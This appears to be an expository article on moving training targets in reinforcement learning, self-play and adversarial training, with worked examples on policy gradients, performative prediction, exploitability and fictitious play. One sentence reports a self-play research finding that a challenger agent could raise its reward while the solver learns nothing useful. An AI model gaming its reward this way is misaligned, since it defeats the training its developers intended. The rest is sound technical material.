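# Moving targets in reinforcement learning, self-play and adversarial training: does the training have a fixed objective?

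## How a training target comes to move

Machine learning produces a computer program by adjusting numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out rules. In a neural network, the parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between units, and a large network has billions of them. Adjusting them is called training. In the textbook case, training has a stated aim that stays the same throughout. Much of current practice departs from that case. For instance, a program that learns a game by playing against itself faces a stronger opponent every time it improves. Researchers disagree about whether such training still has one fixed objective.

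### Training on a fixed loss

To train a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, developers might collect 100,000 photographs and label each one. For any setting of the program's parameters, written θ, they can then compute a single number, the loss L(θ), that measures how badly the program does on the whole collection.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each update takes a small step the opposite way:

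θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. In practice each step uses a random handful of photographs, so the computed gradient is an estimate that is right on average.

The photographs and labels don't change during training, so the objective, L, is the same function at step one and at step one million. Anyone with two versions of the program can tell which is better by computing L for both.

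Practitioners often use "loss" and "objective" interchangeably, but here they mean different things. The loss is the number that an update is meant to lower at one step of training. An objective is a fixed goal for training as a whole, either a function of the parameters to optimize or a condition on them to satisfy. In the photograph example, the loss and the objective are the same. When the loss changes from step to step, it is an open question whether training has an objective.

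### Four ways the target moves

Most cases in which the loss changes come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the consequences of its actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. After each action the environment sends back a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the field's key concepts, defines the standard aim as selecting the policy with the highest expected return.

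**The policy's own data change.** In on-policy learning, the policy being trained generates its own data, whereas the photographs existed before training began. Every update to the policy therefore also changes what it will learn from next. A simulated robot learning to walk starts by falling over, so its first data are almost entirely about falls. Once it can manage a few steps, most of its data are about keeping its balance mid-stride.

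In the simplest method of this kind, the program computes the loss by weighting the logarithm of each recorded action's probability by the return of the episode, averaging the results and flipping the sign. A second teaching page, OpenAI's *Extra Material*, lists two differences between this loss and an ordinary one. The data distribution depends on the parameters, and the loss does not measure performance. Its gradient matches that of expected return (with the sign reversed) only at the current parameters and on data from the current policy, so after one step the loss is no longer connected to expected return. If a batch contains actions with negative returns, pushing their probabilities towards zero sends the loss to minus infinity, while the policy may well get worse. OpenAI therefore advises practitioners to watch the average return and ignore the loss. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds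 that because the network determines the next sample it will train on, feedback loops can arise and leave it stuck with self-reinforcing features.

**The learner's own estimates serve as its targets.** Many methods learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from each state or from each action in a state. Waiting until an episode ends to observe the true return is slow, so the usual shortcut, called bootstrapping, is to add the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and use the sum as the target. This target changes as the estimates change.

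Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a corridor of three squares, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, a discount factor of 0.9, and estimates that all start at zero. The target for stepping forward from the first square is 0 in the first two episodes and 0.81 in the third, although the corridor has not changed. The target changed because the first two episodes raised the estimate for the last square to 1 and then the estimate for the middle square to 0.9. The target then stays at 0.81, which is the correct value.

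The target does not always stop moving. When a table holds a separate entry for every state and action, as in the corridor, bootstrapping methods provably converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink properly. With approximations such as neural networks, this guarantee can fail. Murphy gives a well-known counterexample with seven states and a reward of zero everywhere. Every state's true value is therefore zero, which the approximation can represent exactly by setting its eight parameters to zero. Yet the parameters grow without bound if the data come from a policy that takes one action six times out of seven, while the estimates concern a policy that always takes the other action. Murphy traces this to the fact that bootstrapping methods "typically are not minimizing a fixed objective function". Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*,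 likewise treats bootstrapping with a moving approximator as the central difficulty of the deep Q-network, the method that made neural networks good at Atari games. The common remedy is to compute the targets from a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally. The target then moves only when the copy is refreshed, and between refreshes the network has an ordinary fitting problem.

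**Other learners change.** Here the vocabulary of game theory becomes necessary, and rock-paper-scissors supplies most of it. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1:

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Rock then averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the best response is to play paper every time. If the opponent shifts to 20% rock, 50% paper and 30% scissors, the best response becomes scissors.

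*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several agents, uses the same game to explain the moving target problem. The rules of the game don't change, but the environment appears to change from one player's point of view, because the other player is part of that environment and is also learning.

Self-play is training of this kind in which the opponents are current or past versions of the learner itself. How fast the target moves depends on the choice of opponent. A learner that plays a fixed opponent faces an ordinary one-agent problem. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes training against a copy of the current policy as having a continuously moving objective. Its system instead keeps a pool of past versions, draws one at the start of each episode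 and holds it fixed until the episode ends. The pool slows the target's movement but does not stop it, because a pool that grows during training keeps changing the mixture of opponents the learner meets (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*).

The learners can have different roles. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network's loss depends on the parameters of both, but each network can adjust only its own. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies self-play to software engineering, pairing a challenger that sets tasks with a solver that attempts them. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds at a particular intermediate rate, so a task that is ideal now becomes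 too easy once the solver improves. The paper's analysis shows that this movement does not guarantee progress, because a sufficiently intelligent challenger has strategies that increase its reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

**Designers change the reward on a schedule.** A team might reward a simulated robot for staying upright during the first million steps of training, then gradually remove that reward until only distance covered counts. A policy that stands still would score well early in training and badly at the end.

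The update field gives the average update for each setting of the parameters. In the simplest versions of on-policy learning, value learning and self-play, the same parameters (those of all the learners taken together) always produce the same average update, so the field is fixed and the loss changes only because the parameters change. A scheduled reward changes the field itself, so the same parameters get different average updates at different times in training. Frozen copies and pools of past opponents complicate this a little, because the update then depends on stored parameters as well as the current ones.

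### Two things "a fixed objective" could mean

A fixed objective can mean either a function of the parameters that stays the same throughout training and that the updates improve overall, or a condition that the end state meets, however training gets there. Goodfellow's tutorial on generative adversarial networks, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), uses this distinction. The solution to an optimization problem is a minimum, a point where the loss is no higher than at any neighbouring point. The solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others.

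With the cat and dog photographs, we don't need to choose between the two meanings, because training lowers L, and any point where it can lower L no further satisfies the condition for a minimum.

Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Every move earns 0 on average against that mixture, so neither player can gain by deviating. If the opponent plays any other mixture, at least one move earns more than 0, because the three average payoffs always add up to zero and are all zero only when the opponent's mixture is even. The equilibrium is therefore a definite condition that training does not change.

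A function that the updates improve is harder to find. The player's own payoff does not improve steadily. If A plays rock more often, B shifts towards paper and B's payoff rises, but it falls when A then shifts towards scissors. In self-play against an exact copy, the payoff is even less informative because it averages 0 for every policy. Hernandez and colleagues consider a broader function, the expected reward of a policy over all the policies that the other players might use. That function is fixed, but it is intractable to compute outside toy problems.

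A condition can always be turned into a number. For example, exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy beyond the value of the game, and in two-player zero-sum games it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Such a number is an objective in the first sense only if the updates reduce it, which depends on both the learning rule and the game.

### Why the question matters

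Reinforcement learning researchers routinely describe training as the pursuit of a goal, and the reward hypothesis supports this description. As Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state it in their textbook, we can think of goals and purposes as the maximization of expected cumulative reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues argue that the hypothesis needs extending when several learners share an environment, because the task of the whole system does not reduce to maximizing any one agent's return, and a rise in one agent's reward may lower another's. Researchers have not settled on a goal for this setting, and the survey chapter *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes defining an appropriate formal goal as a central challenge of the field. It finds two kinds of goal in the literature, stability of the learning process and adaptation to the other agents' changing behaviour, but a learner that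 keeps adapting may never be stable.

If the updates improve a fixed function, the claim that "training pursues a goal" can be tested: any two versions of a program can be compared, a later version should be better, and a decline is a failure. If there is only a condition on the end state, a comparison halfway through may mean little, and the claim describes an end state that training might not reach. If there is neither, the claim applies to single updates at best. Whether the finished program has goals of its own is a separate question.

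There are five main views on whether training has a fixed objective. The first is that the objective is fixed and only the loss changes. The second is that the objective of self-play is the equilibrium of the game. The third is that training has no objective if its dynamics rotate. The fourth is that the individual players have goals but the joint process does not. The fifth is that the goal is wherever the process settles.

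## The view that on-policy reinforcement learning has a fixed objective

On the first view, on-policy training aims to maximize a fixed objective, the expected return J(θ), and the changing loss is only a device for computing updates. Each setting of the parameters θ defines a policy, and that policy earns some average return in the environment. If the environment and the reward are fixed, the same parameters earn the same average return at the start and end of training. The falling robot and the walking robot generate very different data, but J is the same function for both.

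For J to matter, the updates must be related to it. The case for the view therefore rests on a short piece of calculus showing that the average update points in the direction in which J rises fastest.

### The update follows the slope of expected return

Let z stand for everything that happens in one episode, p_θ(z) for the probability of that episode under the current policy, and F(z) for its return. Then

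J(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) F(z)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. F(z) does not depend on θ, because a given sequence of events earns the same return whichever policy produced it. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so

∇J(θ) = Σ F(z) ∇p_θ(z)

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the return of each episode is fixed and the whole gradient comes from how the data distribution changes with the policy, so the update takes the movement of the data into account. This differs from the cat and dog photographs, where the data were fixed and the gradient came from the loss on each photograph.

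Nobody can list every possible episode, so the learner has to estimate this sum from the episodes it plays. The log-derivative identity makes that possible. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p_θ(z) with p_θ(z) ∇log p_θ(z):

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(z) F(z) ∇log p_θ(z)

The gradient of the expected return can be written as an average over episodes from the current policy. To estimate it, the learner plays some episodes, multiplies each return by the gradient of that episode's log-probability, and averages the results. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

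The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain θ. This leaves the sum of ∇log π_θ(a|s) over the actions taken, where π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The learner can therefore increase J without knowing the transition probabilities. This result is the policy gradient theorem. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies it directly. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the basic algorithm as stochastic gradient ascent on policy performance.

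Most implementations also subtract a baseline, usually the mean return, from each return. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting a constant makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average update, because probabilities add up to 1 and ∇log p_θ therefore averages to zero.

### Why the printed loss is uninformative

The loss in this kind of training is a surrogate loss, a stand-in that matches J only in its gradient at the current policy. Two methods common in training language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), build it from probability ratios, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Leaving aside the limits that both methods place on the ratios, the loss is

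L(θ) = − average of [π_θ(a) / π_old(a)] × advantage

where π_old is the policy that generated the data. Just after the learner collects new data, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The loss is then minus the average advantage, and advantages measured from the mean average to zero.

Suppose a program chooses between two buttons, where the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. It has a single parameter θ and presses left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so J is p, and its slope is p(1 − p). Suppose ten presses give seven lefts and three rights. The mean reward is 0.7, so each left has an advantage of 0.3 and each right has one of −0.7. The advantages sum to 7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 0, but the gradient is not zero, because making left more likely enlarges the seven positive terms and shrinks the three negative ones.

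Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 4 and exact gradients, training goes as follows:

| Updates so far | Expected return J | Surrogate loss on new data | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 0 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 0 | 0.084 |

In this example, the average surrogate loss is exactly −(p_new − p_old), the negative of the gain in J since the last data collection. It starts at zero, falls as the policy improves, and returns to zero when new data arrive, so the loss alone can make it look as if the policy isn't improving. In longer episodes, the loss matches the negative of the gain only for small policy changes, because a changed policy also reaches different states.

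GRPO has the same property when answers are simply right or wrong. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO's surrogate for a question is then √(p(1 − p)) · (A − B), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and A and B are the average ratio scores of the correct and wrong answers. At a new policy both averages are 1, so the surrogate is zero whether the model solves 5% of the questions or 95%.

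The blog post *rl qa* (2021) disputes OpenAI's claim that such a loss function "means nothing", arguing that it still supervises a neural network, given parameters and data. This is right for a single update. But the loss is computed on different data at each update, so a series of loss values can't show progress.

J can be used to compare policies from different updates. Wang and colleagues define the improvement at each update as the new policy's J minus the old one's. Over a training run, these improvements add up to the final J minus the initial J, because the intermediate values cancel. Since a better surrogate value on one batch does not guarantee a better policy, their method also compares the average reward on each new batch with that of recent batches. It reinforces the previous update if the reward rose and counteracts it if the reward fell. These comparisons make sense only if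 the same function scores all the policies.

### Which fixed function the updates climb

The calculus above applies to the simplest form of the policy gradient. Practical methods rescale the advantages, usually to reduce noise, and this can change which objective the updates maximize. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the consequences for language models that receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

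In their setting, the model gives several answers to a question, each answer gets a weight, and the update is the weighted sum of the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities. An answer's weight may depend on whether it is correct and on how many of the other answers are correct. Let p be the probability that the model answers this question correctly. Davis and Recht show that the average update is κ(p)∇p for some function κ. Because p is a single number, there is a function h whose derivative is κ, and by the chain rule this average update is the gradient of h(p). Averaging h(p) over the questions gives a fixed function of the parameters, and training does gradient ascent on it.

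The choice of weights determines h. REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so h(p) is p itself. Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages over the correct ones, which makes h nearly the logarithm of p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which makes h nearly the arcsine of the square root of p, up to a constant factor. The multipliers show the practical difference:

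| Method | Function it climbs, in the ideal case | Multiplier at p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

Compared with REINFORCE, rejection sampling puts far more weight on questions the model almost always gets wrong. GRPO does this less strongly and also puts extra weight on questions the model almost always gets right. These figures assume many answers per question. With eight answers, the multiplier for rejection sampling at p = 0.01 is about 7.7 instead of 100, because most groups contain no correct answer and the method skips them. GRPO implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation, and as that constant grows, the function moves back towards p.

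Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. With a single question, all of them rank policies in the same order, since each rises whenever p rises. With many questions and a sufficiently expressive model, the optimum for all of them is to answer every question correctly every time. They compare the choice to that between log loss and hinge loss, two standard classification losses that give similar classifiers when data are plentiful. They expect the best choice to depend on the task and concede that the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions.

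The functions can rank policies differently when a model can't get everything right. Suppose a small model can reach success rates of either 90% and 10% on two questions, or 50% and 45%. The average of p is higher for the first option (0.5 against 0.475), while the average of log p is higher for the second (about −0.75 against −1.20). The average of the arcsine function is slightly higher for the first. So Davis and Recht's result supports the claim that there is a fixed objective, but it also means that an engineer who rescales advantages to reduce noise may have unintentionally changed the objective. Their proof relies on right-or-wrong rewards, which let one number per question summarize the policy. With graded rewards, the update can depend on more than one number, and the step from κ to h no longer follows automatically.

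### Learners that take their data as given

The policy gradient method performs gradient ascent on J because its updates account for the policy's effect on its own data. Other learners affect their data in the same way, but their updates leave that effect out.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The map from θ to D(θ) is fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. There is therefore a fixed function to minimize, the performative risk, which is the model's expected loss on the data that its deployment produces.

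The usual response to shifting data is to retrain on the latest batch as if it were permanent. This leads towards a performatively stable model, which has the lowest loss any model could have on the data it induces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the data a stable model induces cannot refute the model's optimality. A performatively optimal model, one with the lowest performative risk, need not be stable.

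A small example shows the gap. Let the loss be θ²/2 − zθ, where z is a data point, and let the mean of z be 1 + θ/4, so that a larger θ pushes the data upwards. If the mean were fixed at m, the best choice would be θ = m. Each round of retraining therefore sets

θ_new = 1 + θ_old / 4

From θ = 0 this gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, approaching 4/3, which is the stable point. To find the optimum, we substitute the mean into the loss:

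θ²/2 − θ(1 + θ/4) = θ²/4 − θ

This performative risk is lowest at θ = 2, where it equals −1. At the stable point it is only −8/9, or about −0.89.

If retraining starts from the optimum, θ = 2, it moves θ to 1.5, then to 1.375, and on towards 4/3. The performative risk rises from −1 to −0.94, then to −0.90, and on towards −0.89. Each round makes the deployed model worse, even though it lowers the loss on the latest data.

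*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient of performative risk into two parts. The first comes from the loss with the data held fixed, and the second from the change in the data. In this example they are 3θ/4 − 1 and −θ/4. Gradient descent on the latest data uses only the first part, so it stops at θ = 4/3, where that part is zero. The full gradient is θ/2 − 1, which is zero at θ = 2. Izzo and colleagues estimate the second part from past deployments, and can use the same log-derivative identity as REINFORCE. In reinforcement learning, the return of a given episode doesn't depend on θ, so the first part is zero and the policy gradient is just the second part. A reinforcement learner also has an easier task than the bank, because it can compute the probabilities of its own actions, while the bank has to estimate how its customers will react.

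Retraining in this example does follow a fixed function, 3θ²/8 − θ, whose gradient is 3θ/4 − 1, but that function isn't the performative risk. With one parameter, any smooth update rule is the gradient of some function, which is not true in general with more parameters.

How much the omission matters depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ρ is below 1, where ρ is the sensitivity of the data to the parameters, multiplied by the smoothness constant of the loss and divided by the loss's minimum curvature. In this example ρ is 1/4, and each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter of its previous value. They also bounded the distance between stable and optimal points. If θ is limited to values between 0 and 2, the bound for this example is 1, and the actual distance is 2/3. In *Outside the Echo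 Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal when the data react more strongly, and identify conditions under which minimizing performative risk directly is practical.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved a hardness result for the many-parameter version of the same quadratic loss. Once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum, and no efficient method is known for that problem.

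Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by choosing a model at random. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds ends up close to or below that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among the models such an algorithm produces is approximately stable on average, however the data depend on the model. In one of their examples, taken from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number θ, and the outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. No single model is stable, and retraining on the latest data with squared loss jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data instead produces models that gather around 1/2, which is also the optimum. Stable models need not be optimal in other cases, and Farina and Perdomo guarantee only stability in general.

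### What the view assumes

The derivation of the policy gradient dropped the environment's terms because they did not contain θ. That step requires a fixed environment. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, treat ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the policy has no effect on the environment's rules. A recommender system can violate this condition by changing its users' tastes. If users always react to a given policy in the same way, the objective is still a fixed function of the policy: the return it earns in the environment it produces. But the ordinary policy gradient is no longer the gradient of that function, because it omits the policy's effect on the environment. Earlier methods for this setting retrain against the latest environment until they reach a stable policy, which can be worse than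 the best one. Chen and Huang instead estimate the full gradient by changing the policy slightly and measuring the result.

Lotteries help less here than in prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment in which, for every lottery over policies, some other policy does better by a fixed margin, even with the environment's reactions held fixed. If the reaction also depends on earlier policies, a policy's parameters alone no longer determine its return. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a remedy for the corresponding problem in prediction, which is to score each model by its loss after it has been in use long enough for the data to settle. This gives a fixed function again if the data do settle.

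The view also assumes a fixed reward. If designers change F partway through, the updates climb one function before the change and another after it.

Finally, the view assumes exact gradients, or estimates that are right on average and steps small enough that the gradient stays roughly accurate. The theorem covers one update on new data. PPO typically takes several steps on each batch, and only the first uses data from the current policy. OpenAI notes that typical implementations estimate advantages from discounted returns but otherwise use the formula for undiscounted returns, so whether practical updates are the gradient of any function is a separate question. Even with exact gradients, training can stop at a local peak of J far below the highest one.

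A learning opponent removes the first of these assumptions, because the player's expected return then depends on parameters that the player does not control.

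## The view that the equilibrium is the objective of self-play

Against a fixed opponent, a game-playing program has the kind of objective described in the last section, its expected return against that opponent. A program playing an exact copy of itself has no such objective. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options, a beginner and a champion both average zero against themselves, so training can't improve this score. On the second view, the objective is the equilibrium of the game.

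### Stronger against whom?

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats a game as a function φ(v, w) that gives agent v's score against agent w. An agent is one complete setting of a program's parameters. The score could be the probability that v wins, minus 1/2. Swapping the agents flips the sign of the score, so φ(v, v) = 0.

In a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the score is the difference between the ratings:

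φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The slope of this score with respect to v is the slope of f for any opponent, so self-play does gradient ascent on f even though the score against the copy stays at zero. The moving opponent can even help. In the Elo model used for chess ratings, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. The curve flattens once a learner is far stronger than a fixed opponent, and learning stalls. Playing against a copy avoids this because the two players are always evenly matched.

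In a cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, so its average score over all opponents is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this type is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, and that an agent's rating in the transitive part is its average score against all agents.

For example, suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. Subtracting 50% from each win rate gives scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging over all three agents gives ratings of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The differences between these ratings give expected scores of 0.2 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C, and 0.4 for A against C. Subtracting the expected scores from the actual ones leaves 0.2 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C, and 0.2 for C against A, which is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

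The rating is a fixed function, the same broad average that Hernandez and colleagues considered, but it depends on the population. If 90% of the agents are copies of C and A and B make up 5% each, B's rating is 0.34 and A's is 0.20, even though A still beats B 90% of the time.

In a purely cyclic game the rating has nothing to rank. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and

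φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent beats everyone in the half-turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors. Every agent's rating, averaged over the whole disc, is zero.

In self-play, the gradient of the score is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so small updates carry the agent clockwise around the disc. Each version beats the one before it, but once the agent is more than halfway round, it loses to the version it started from. Balduzzi and colleagues write that we want agents to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

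### The worst-case opponent

The equilibrium view answers that question by judging every policy against its worst opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the value is the highest average score that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. The exploitability of a policy π is then:

exploitability(π) = value − (lowest average score of π against any opponent)

In a symmetric game the value is zero, so exploitability is simply what a best response wins against π. In rock-paper-scissors, with policies listed as the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, it works out as follows:

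| Policy | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mostly rock (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exploitability is never negative here, because an opponent can always copy the policy and tie. It depends only on the policy and the rules of the game, not on the current opponent or the stage of training. It can therefore rank any two versions of a program, which the self-play score cannot do.

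Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) state this view in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calling the reduction of exploitability a "sensible and tractable objective" for two-player zero-sum games. Maximizing expected return requires specifying an opponent or mix of opponents, and they point out that the right mix may be unknown or may not exist. A policy with zero exploitability at least ties on average against any opponent. They add that in complex games, a policy with low but positive exploitability also tends to win reliably in practice.

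### Fictitious play

The view would be less convincing if no learning process reached the equilibrium. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, does so with a simple rule. In each round, both players

1. count how often the opponent has made each move so far,
2. choose a best response to those frequencies, and
3. add the new moves to the counts.

Suppose both players start with rock and keep their current move when another move only ties with it. They then play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on. The table shows the state just before each change of move:

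| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Next move | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.30 | 1 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 0.21 | 1 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 0.16 | 1 |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | Rock | 0.13 | 1 |

The latest move cycles forever, and an opponent who knows it always wins. The average of the past moves approaches the uniform mixture. Each change of move adds only 1 to the total that the best fixed move would have won against the past moves. Because the runs of the same move keep getting longer, this total grows like the square root of the number of rounds. The average's exploitability is this total divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks towards zero.

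For programs, playing the average means drawing a past version at random at the start of each game and using it until the end. Averaging the networks' parameters would generally give a different policy. As *XDO* (2021) describes, neural fictitious self-play avoids storing every version by training a second network to imitate the past best responses.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. A continuous-time version shows why. Let x and y be the two players' averages, let a and b be best responses to them, and let r be the first player's payoff. The sum of the two players' exploitabilities is

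W = r(a, y) − r(x, b)

The averages move towards the best responses, so x changes at rate a − x and y at rate b − y. Then

dW/dt = r(a, b − y) − r(a − x, b) = −r(a, y) + r(x, b) = −W

The two r(a, b) terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, so total exploitability falls as e^(−t). *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020) recounts this result from earlier proofs. Total exploitability is therefore a Lyapunov function, a function that never rises along a process's path, even if the process doesn't follow the function's gradient.

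Exploitability does not decline this steadily when play proceeds in separate rounds. In the example above, the average's exploitability falls to 1/3 after three rounds and then rises to 1/2 after the fourth, because the players keep playing paper for one round too many. Requiring a decline at every step can cause the method to get stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, considered a greedy version that always takes the step that gives the lowest total exploitability. From rock, it moves both players to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if the tie goes to paper, the best step size is zero and the method stops moving. They fix this by requiring a small minimum step, which sometimes raises exploitability.

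Convergence can also be very slow. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting exploitability to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a 20-move game in which the same reduction takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, and larger games that converge even more slowly.

### Double oracle and its descendants

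Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, replaces the average with an equilibrium over a growing pool of strategies:

1. Start with one strategy per player.
2. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only strategies from the pool.
3. Find each player's best response to that equilibrium in the full game, and add it to the pool.
4. Stop when neither best response gains anything.

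In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the best response is paper, which is added to the pool. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three are in the pool, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture and the process stops. Scissors, the last strategy added, has an exploitability of 1, so again the solution is the mixture rather than the latest strategy.

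Double oracle must end at an equilibrium if the game has finitely many strategies, because every round before the last adds a new one, but it may have to add nearly all of them. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number allowed. The best response to any smaller number is the next one up, so if double oracle starts from zero, it needs more than a million rounds with 20-digit binary numbers. They note that in practice the algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

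Exploitability can also rise during training. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with three strategies in which the second beats the first by 1 and the third beats the second by 2. Double oracle starts with the first strategy and moves entirely to the second, so each player's exploitability rises from 1 to 2. The paper's variant instead chooses the mixture of strategies in its pool that is least exploitable in the full game. In this example it plays the first strategy two thirds of the time, which lowers each player's exploitability to 2/3. Because the pool only grows, exploitability never rises. However, *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) notes that both methods lack bounds on their rate of convergence.

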